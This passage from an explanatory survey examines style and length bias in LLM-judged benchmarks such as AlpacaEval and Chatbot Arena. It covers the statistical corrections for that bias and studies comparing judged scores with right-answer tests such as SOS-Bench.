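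The tested models also have to differ in the trait. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge, and on 10 percent of the prompts a model's answer is as good as the baseline's but uses markdown while the baseline's uses plain prose. A bias of 0.76 would raise the model's win rate on those prompts from 50 to 88 percent, which would add 3.8 points to its overall score. The bias would add 15.2 points if this happened on 40 percent of the prompts, and nothing if the baseline also used markdown. The 0.76 comes from Soumik's experiment, but the other quantities depend on the answers that the models on a particular leaderboard write.

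Awuni and colleagues compare their average family advantage of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval 2's top ten. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps, which have a median of 1.09 points. They are also careful with this comparison, because their figure comes from older open models judging each other, while AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo. To measure a bias's effect on that leaderboard, a tester would have to change the ranked models' answers, for example by removing their formatting, and have the same judge score them again.

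## Statistical corrections for length and style

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that their judge favored longer answers, but they did not correct for this at first because the people in their data had a similar preference. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, they saw that models could use length to raise their scores in ways that human readers would probably not reward. In 2024 they added the length-controlled win rate, and Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for its human votes a few months later.

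### How the length-controlled win rate works

The correction estimates what the tested model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues do this without rewriting any answers. They use the existing verdicts to estimate how much the judge's preference depends on length, then calculate what the preference would be with no difference in length.

They use logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms. The function logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any sum t into a number between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives one half. For instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b is

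P = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the model term. It stands for the tested model's general advantage over the baseline and is the same for every instruction.

The middle part is the length term. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this pair of models. Tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length adds less. If φ is 0.79, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's adds 0.60 to the sum, and an answer two standard deviations longer adds 0.76.

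The last part is the instruction term. γ_x measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much this matters for the tested model. For example, the baseline may be better at coding than at other tasks, which makes it harder to beat on coding instructions. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions:

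length-controlled win rate = 100 · E[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and the length term is +0.6. The raw win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55 percent. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent. According to the regression, the model leads because of the length of its answers.

Like a raw win rate, the corrected score is 50% when a baseline is compared with itself, and the scores before and after swapping the two models add up to 100%. This is because every term is zero in the first case and changes sign in the second. Dividing a win rate by length would usually break these rules.

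Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other terms for one model at a time, so new entries don't change older scores. The length coefficient φ therefore comes from comparing a single model's answers across instructions to see whether it does better where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. If a model writes more about subjects it knows well, the regression may attribute some of the effect of its knowledge to length and remove the credit for it.

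### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. A good correction should keep a model's score about the same under both instructions.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Controlled, concise | Controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
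| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate changed by 41 points between concise and verbose answers, while its length-controlled win rate changed by only 10. The correction worked even better for Mixtral but did much less for the other four models. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by being verbose, compared with 15 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Dubois and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 25 to 10 percent, because they divide the spread of each model's scores by their level, and most controlled scores are higher. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something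 useful.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models that appeared on both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this increase, calculated by resampling the data, was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not firm. The Arena ratings were uncorrected, and Arena's voters also favour long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave more weight to length than the voters did, but it does not show that the corrected score measures quality independently of length.

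The leaderboard of March 2024 changed considerably. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, and most other models wrote less, so their scores went up.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
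| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | down 8 |

The last three are open models that their developers had tuned on preferences between answers. The Snorkel model, built on a small Mistral model, was almost six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the correction and ten points behind afterwards. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. Guanaco-13B fell even further, by 12 places, but it was near the bottom of the table, where losing half a point was enough to cause that drop.

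The order of five well-separated models also stayed the same when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but the scores changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a controlled win rate of 30.2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5 with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3 with Mistral Large.

### Alternatives to the regression

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

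They also tried to cheat each method. They took GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The short answers nearly always lose, so a naive regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at full length.

| Method | Points gained by cheating | Sensitivity to verbosity | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
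|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |

The length-balanced method fails because one of its two groups can be tiny. If a model's answer is longer on only ten of 805 instructions, those ten account for half of its score, and someone gaming the benchmark can choose which ten they are.

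The regression first gave the shortened answers a win rate of 25.9, although their raw win rate was 3.7. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The win rate fell to 12.2, and the scores of models with unaltered answers hardly changed. Even without the penalty, shortening the answers would not have improved the score, since complete answers from three versions of GPT-4 had length-controlled win rates between 30 and 38.

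Length normalisation resisted this cheat better, but the researchers chose the regression because it did slightly better on the other two measures, estimates a clearly defined quantity, and gives a result that readers can interpret as a win rate. Once fitted, the regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, and therefore the ranking under a different baseline. The researchers tested it only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions.

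### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to human votes. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. With ratings β_A and β_B, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Each z is a relative difference between the two answers, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS rescales so that the four coefficients are comparable. A gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference in length of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The style-controlled ratings are the values of β once the γ terms account for the effects of style.

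Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the rescaled measure raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent, or about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

The table gives the overall ranks of some of the models in August 2024, first without a correction and then with three versions of it.

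| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

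AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Chatbot Arena uses one for all of them. In Chatbot Arena, a model whose long answers are full of useful detail therefore loses as much credit for a given length as a model that pads. LMSYS also acknowledges that explaining reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better, and that a regression on past votes can't separate the two effects.

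In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. A language model classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Emojis made almost no difference once the formula included the other features, and length still had the strongest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238.

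Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Scale AI also counts loading time as part of style, because users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that reasoning improved results on difficult prompts, so when an answer is slow because the model reasoned, correcting for loading time removes some of the benefit of that reasoning.

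Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, appears to use style control by default for its main text ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while the operators studied how style affects search answers. This exception implies that style control was already standard elsewhere. Arena's 2026 *FAQ* describes it as part of the current method. In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from one-model chats it had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

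### Is length a bias or part of quality?

In the worked example, length added 0.6 to the sum. Suppose that 0.4 of this came from useful details that would not fit into a shorter answer, and 0.2 came from padding. Removing only the padding's contribution would give logistic(0), or 50 percent, which lies between the raw 55 and the controlled 40. The regression cannot find this figure because it measures length in characters, which does not separate useful details from padding.

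Judges sometimes reward padding, as the tests with repeated lists and wordy rewrites showed. But Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mostly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate using conditional entropy. It usually grows with length.

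To test the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo write biased, illogical or toxic answers with about as much information as its normal ones. These lost most of their comparisons with the normal answers. So did answers that repeated the same text three times, which added length but no information. To test the second part, they changed the instructions only to ask for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers won more often than the normal ones, and the concise answers less often.

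They also had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions within five length ranges and compared the results with its standard answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Permitted length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The judge preferred longer answers only up to a point, and the longest answers did worse than the second longest. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because very long answers become less consistent. The correction removed most of the effect of length for the first four length ranges. Its low score for the longest answers is harder to interpret. They may have been worse than expected for their length, or the regression may have had too few comparisons at similar lengths to predict reliably.

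Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals then judged answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written under three different instructions. They compared these answers with the model's standard answers and, separately, with answers of similar length, a method Hu and colleagues call AdapAlpaca.

| Instruction | People, actual lengths | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
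|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it is much further from people's verdicts on the actual answers than the raw win rate is. This comparison is not quite fair, because the controlled win rate is meant to predict the result at equal lengths. The last column is therefore the better standard, and the controlled win rate is closer to it than the raw win rate is in all three rows.

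The results for two weaker models support the criticism more strongly. When both were compared with win rates between answers of similar length, the controlled rate was closer in three of six cases and the raw rate in the other three. The controlled rate was far too high for concise answers. For Llama 3 70B's concise answers it was 25.7 percent, although people preferred them only 7.2 percent of the time even when the rival answer was also short. These answers had flaws besides their length, and the correction didn't lower their score enough to reflect them.

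When the judge compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers with rival answers of similar length, the win rates it gave were within about one percentage point of those people gave. Matching lengths before judging may therefore work better than correcting for them afterwards. However, it requires several baseline answers to every instruction, and an answer limited to 200 words may omit something important. Matching lengths also shows how much of an improvement remains without extra length. Preference training raised the score of the 70B version of the open model TÜLU 2 by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with matched lengths, so most of the gain was not due to length.

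The right length also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect readers to want a fuller answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but expect a sentence or two to be enough when the question is what makes garlic taste sharp. They studied reward models and compared their own correction with two existing ones. The existing corrections reduce the effect of length on every question, while theirs adjusts it to the question.

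| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors on length-neutral questions | Errors on length-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Uniform correction, changed data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Uniform correction, changed model | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Correction that depends on the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The last two columns make the pattern look clearer than it is. Bu and colleagues sorted the questions by the relative lengths of the answers that people had chosen and rejected, so a model that scores longer answers higher was bound to do well in one group and badly in the other. Overall agreement, which this sorting doesn't affect, fell by 3 to 4 points with both uniform corrections and rose by 1 point with the flexible one.

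Uniform corrections can improve accuracy. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the average score that a reward model gives to answers of a certain length and subtract it. This assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which is disputed, but it raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, by an average of 3.1 points. The most biased models gained the most, and the worst result was a loss of 1 point. Whether a uniform correction helps thus depends on how biased the scorer is and how often the questions need a long answer.

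Which score is useful also depends on the user's needs. Someone who reads answers on a phone may want to know which model is better at equal length. The raw win rate is also relevant for users who want a thorough briefing, because a model that has to be told to write more is less useful to them.

### What remains in the corrected score

A length correction adjusts a model's score for the length of its answers, but the result is still a single number. The writing specialist and the all-rounder from the earlier example would still tie on an even mix of prompts if both wrote answers as long as the baseline's. AlpacaEval's regression estimates how each model's results vary with the difficulty of the instruction, but the leaderboard averages over this variation. The judge's preferences in formatting and tone, and any preference for its own style, still affect the model term. Arena's correction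 also adjusts for some formatting, but its single rating still combines accuracy, clarity and everything else voters care about.

The raw and length-controlled scores are more informative together. The correction raised Claude 3 Opus's score by 11.4 points and lowered the Snorkel model's by 4.9, which shows that Claude had been losing some comparisons because its answers were short, while the Snorkel model had been winning some because its answers were long.

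## Do high judged scores go with correct and safe answers?

Correcting for length reduces the reward for padding, but it does not show whether a model's answers are true or safe. Researchers can check this by seeing whether the models a judge scores highly also do well on tests with right answers. They can also put errors into answers and measure how far the score falls. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did both in *Style Outweighs Substance* and concluded that LLM judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. Their judges date from November 2023 to October 2024, and most of the models in their experiments were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024.

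### Correlations between benchmarks

Feuer and colleagues first compared how eight leading models scored on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes. The other two, LiveBench and HELM, use questions with right answers. LiveBench has about 1,000 regularly replaced questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. In one task, the model must correct the typos in a scientific abstract and change nothing else. HELM, from Stanford University, is a large collection of tests with reference answers. A correlation of 1 between two benchmarks means that their scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

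| Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two benchmarks with right answers agree closely with each other, and so do the two that measure preference. The two kinds agree less with each other, and least when the preferences come from an LLM judge.

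Eight models are too few to establish this pattern. By the standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40 and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81, so the true correlations could be the same.

Choosing only leading models also lowers the correlations, because their scores differ so little. *LiveBench* (2024) tested 40 models. Across all the models it shared with each leaderboard, it reports a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, compared with 0.65 and 0.51 for the eight models.

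Newer models show the same effect. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) gives the scores of 23 models on several benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks have right answers. MixEval uses existing test questions that resemble what real users ask, and IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum word count. The paper's scores give the following correlations.

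| Benchmarks | All 23 models | Top eight on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard and IFEval | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| Arena-Hard and MixEval | 0.72 | −0.21 |
| MixEval and IFEval | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Across all 23 models, those with higher judged scores also tend to give more correct answers, mainly because the weak models do badly at everything. This relationship disappears among the top eight, though that is a small sample, and even the two tests with right answers agree less with each other in this group. Still, a lead on Arena-Hard is not a reliable sign that one leading model is more accurate than another.

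IFEval also predicted human votes about as well as the judge did. Across the 23 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.92, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. This can happen even if voters don't care whether a model follows instructions about things like word counts, because models that follow them well tend to be good at other things too.

Human votes may themselves reflect style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to use surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict which of two answers people had preferred. The best program predicted MT-Bench's human votes correctly 67.4 percent of the time. The researchers could not tell whether people largely vote on such features or whether better answers also tend to look different.

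### Grades for separate criteria

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's judging prompt to find out what drives the judge's verdict. The new prompt told the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. It also told the judge to treat each criterion separately and not to favour longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as judges. The researchers then calculated how closely the evaluated models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores.

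| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style doesn't prove that judges decide by style. The judge gives all its verdicts in one reply, so an answer it favors for other reasons may also get a good style grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. A judge that chose winners only by correctness and then gave them the better style grade would also produce a perfect correlation.

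A halo effect seems more likely given how the prompt defined style, which was as varied, conversational writing without needless lists or generic introductions. The judge placed a tuned 8B model above a version of GPT-4, even though Feuer and colleagues describe the 8B model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. The style grades apparently measured something other than the style the prompt described.

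The choice of models also raises the correlations. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model that cannot hold a conversation, to versions of GPT-4. A model that writes nonsense scores poorly on style, completeness and correctness alike.

The researchers also analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments to see which grades varied together. Correctness, completeness and style depended about equally on one shared factor, and the results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style grades. Because the judge separates the two so poorly, readers can't tell from its verdict which one decided it.

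Safety was almost independent of the other criteria. The shared factors explained only 4 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's safety grades, and most models had nearly the same safety score. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, so models seldom have a chance to give unsafe answers. A high score on such prompts is therefore poor evidence of safety, whatever the judge prioritizes.

### One false statement or a rude tone

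Altering the answers is a better way to find out what causes a verdict. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of answers from their highest-scoring model, Magpie+DPO. For one set, team members changed one important fact in each answer. For the other three, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every answer in a different style without changing its claims. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, because the usual GPT-4 Turbo cost too much. The table shows how much the model's score fell, as a percentage of its original score. The last column applies these losses to a hypothetical model with a win rate of 40 percent.

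| Change to every answer | Loss | Win rate, starting from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 36.8 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| As concise as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6 |

The changes differed greatly in size. One published example is a long answer about building a chatbot that can search spreadsheets and PDF files. To make it wrong, the team changed a single line so that it advised the user to format the data inconsistently. In the sarcastic version, nearly every line mocks the user. The team had told GPT-4o-mini to make the tone as rude and jeering as possible and to try to annoy the reader.

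The concise version lost content as well as style. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to delete helpful tips and strip comments from code. In the chatbot example, it cut the advice to choose specific software libraries down to "Choose NLP and question-answering libraries." A user who needed the advice could reasonably prefer the original.

The experiment therefore does not show that the judge weights tone seven times as heavily as truth. To compare the two fairly, the researchers could have people rate how much worse each change made the answers, or have the judge compare a polite answer that is wrong throughout with a rude one that is right. The result is still worrying, because a model that put a false statement into every answer would lose only about an eighth of its score with this judge, and could easily stay ahead of a more accurate rival. How much it should lose depends on the error, since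 a wrong detail in a film recommendation matters less than a wrong dose of medicine.

Not every trick worked on the judge. When the researchers inserted references into another model's answers to make them look authoritative, the score fell by 48 or 49 percent, depending on how the references were chosen and placed. GPT-4o-mini often called the citations unnecessary.

### SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style", from 19 existing tests with right answers. It has 152,380 questions in three groups. The knowledge group includes facts, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The instruction-following group uses IFEval and part of LiveBench. The safety group has twelve tests, which check things such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its rules and avoids social stereotypes.

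They used it to study preference training, mainly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Each row of the table gives a Llama 3 8B model's scores before and after DPO. The models are named after the conversations used in their first round of training.

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
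|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Magpie's judged score more than doubled and Tulu's almost tripled, while all three models lost some knowledge. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for Magpie. (An appendix gives UltraChat a safety score of 46.8 after DPO instead of 48.5, which would turn its small gain into a loss.)

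Magpie after DPO scored 40.8 on Arena-Hard, almost ten times as much as Tulu before DPO. Yet Tulu did better in all three groups of right-answer tests, which measured knowledge, instruction following and safety.

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried five methods of preference training on the UltraChat model. IPO, the method with the highest Arena-Hard score, scored lowest on knowledge and instruction following but highest on safety. ORPO scored slightly higher than the untuned model on knowledge and instruction following but 4.8 points lower on safety. No method was best at everything, so a developer has to decide which losses to accept and can't see them from the judged score alone.

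By contrast, models trained on more data in the first round had better results in all three groups but did not score higher on Arena-Hard. Of the two Vicuna-7B models, the one trained on more data also scored higher on MMLU but not on MT-Bench.

These experiments show that judged scores and right-answer scores can diverge in small models. They do not show that preference training always reduces a model's knowledge, because they used only one preference dataset and did not include larger models. SOS-Bench is also an imperfect measure of honesty and safety. It uses knowledge as a proxy for honesty, though a model can know the truth and still mislead. One of its safety tests, WMDP, gives credit for wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, so a model can look safer because it knows less.

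### What right-answer tests miss

A weak correlation with right-answer tests is not necessarily a fault in a judged benchmark. People built judged benchmarks to measure qualities that an answer key cannot capture, and if the two kinds of score always matched, the judge would be redundant. LiveBench acknowledges that its method cannot score a request for a travel guide to Hawaii. Its instruction-following tasks may ask a model to summarise a newspaper article in a set number of words, but the program checks only whether the model obeyed such rules, so a dull or misleading summary of the right length can get full marks.

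Preference training may therefore have made the Llama models clearer or more helpful in ways that SOS-Bench does not measure. The drop in knowledge would still matter to someone who relies on the models for facts, but someone who wants help wording an email might prefer the new versions.

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for such differences using human raters instead of an LLM judge. They ran 160 right-answer tests on each of four sizes of the Llama 2 chat model. More than 2,000 people also compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, on over 11,000 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. In most areas, models that scored higher on the tests were also rated higher. Ratings for help with language, such as making a note to a neighbour friendlier, were unrelated to scores on most of the tests.

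Models with better test scores did worse with the raters on safety and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be easier to lead into harmful behaviour, or that the safety measures may be poor. With only four models, all from one family, any two measures that grow with model size will correlate strongly. But if usefulness rises while safety falls, an average over both kinds of prompt could go up and hide the loss.

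### Do newer judges catch more errors?

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and newer judges are much better at spotting the wrong answers in JudgeBench. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 88.9 percent of the pairs.

Newer judges also give low grades to reasoning that is wrong throughout. In *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges graded explanations of investment decisions. Explanations with wrong reasoning averaged 1.44, however well written they were, while honest ones averaged 4.35. But the panel also gave very low grades to terse explanations whatever their substance, much as GPT-4o-mini did with the concise answers. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of judges that rank research ideas, changing an idea's substance moved it by 2.9 places and changing its rhetoric moved it by 1.9. Substance had the larger effect,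 despite the paper's title, but the changes of substance may simply have been bigger.

A single altered claim is harder to catch. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on edited sentences about scientific results. Some edits overstated the evidence, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves" or by extending a result from one river basin to all river basins. Others changed only the format, word order or formality. Three people checked which edits changed the claim.

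The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that at least 90 percent of the harmless edits did not change its verdict. On average, the verdict changed for 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the claim and 5.5 percent of the harmless ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1 percent of the altered claims. Judges detected removed hedges least often, at 21 percent.

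These were mostly small models, and exaggeration in a single sentence is a narrow kind of error, so the result does not show how often leading judges miss a false fact in a full answer. It is consistent with the 2024 result, in which judges penalized one wrong fact only mildly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites similar work by Qian and colleagues, in which judges accepted claims that went beyond their cited passages.

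Telling a judge to give accuracy more weight may not change a score much. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard's second version. When the instructions made factual and technical accuracy the main criterion, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by only 0.49 points, well within the margin of error, although the outcome changed on 26.9 percent of the prompts. Most of those changes were noise, since 21.2 percent of outcomes also changed when Yorke reran the usual instructions. The judge may already have given accuracy most of the weight on such prompts, or the changes may have helped each model about equally, and a comparison of two models cannot show which.

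Better accuracy on a general test does not necessarily carry over to safety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading commercial judges were more accurate than open models on the general test RewardBench, but most of that lead disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety. On RewardBench, judges from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Adding a leading judge from another company is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

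## What happens when developers aim at the score

A judge's habits matter more once developers know about them, because developers can then train a model on the kind of answer that judges reward. They can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Raising scores is expensive, but in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) considers it much better understood than building a meaningful benchmark for the strongest models.

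### Training on the longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca's training set. The full set holds 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The researchers compared the result with models trained on the full set, on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand. For another version, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite the long answers, using a prompt that suggested changes such as adding bullet points.

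| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 2.74 | 586 | 3.74 |
| 1,000 with the highest grades | 2.69 | 745 | 3.63 |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 2.74 | 1,360 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 1,810 | 3.96 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00 | 1,732 | 4.18 |

The gain from length alone is small on AlpacaEval 2, from 2.74 to 3.16. That is less than the standard error of about 0.6 points that all-or-nothing verdicts would have at this level, though graded verdicts vary less. Direct comparisons on 1,030 other instructions gave a clearer result. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers 46.3 percent of the time and the LIMA model 28.3 percent of the time, and the rest were ties.

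Human raters also preferred the long answers. In 425 comparisons, the model trained on the longest answers had a win rate of 71.0 percent against the model trained on all 52,000 examples. The researchers had told the raters to ignore length, which suggests that the raters at least partly preferred the content of the longer answers. But the other model's answers were only about a third as long on AlpacaEval, and raters may not be able to ignore a difference that large. The raters also didn't compare the long-answer model with LIMA or judge the rewritten version.

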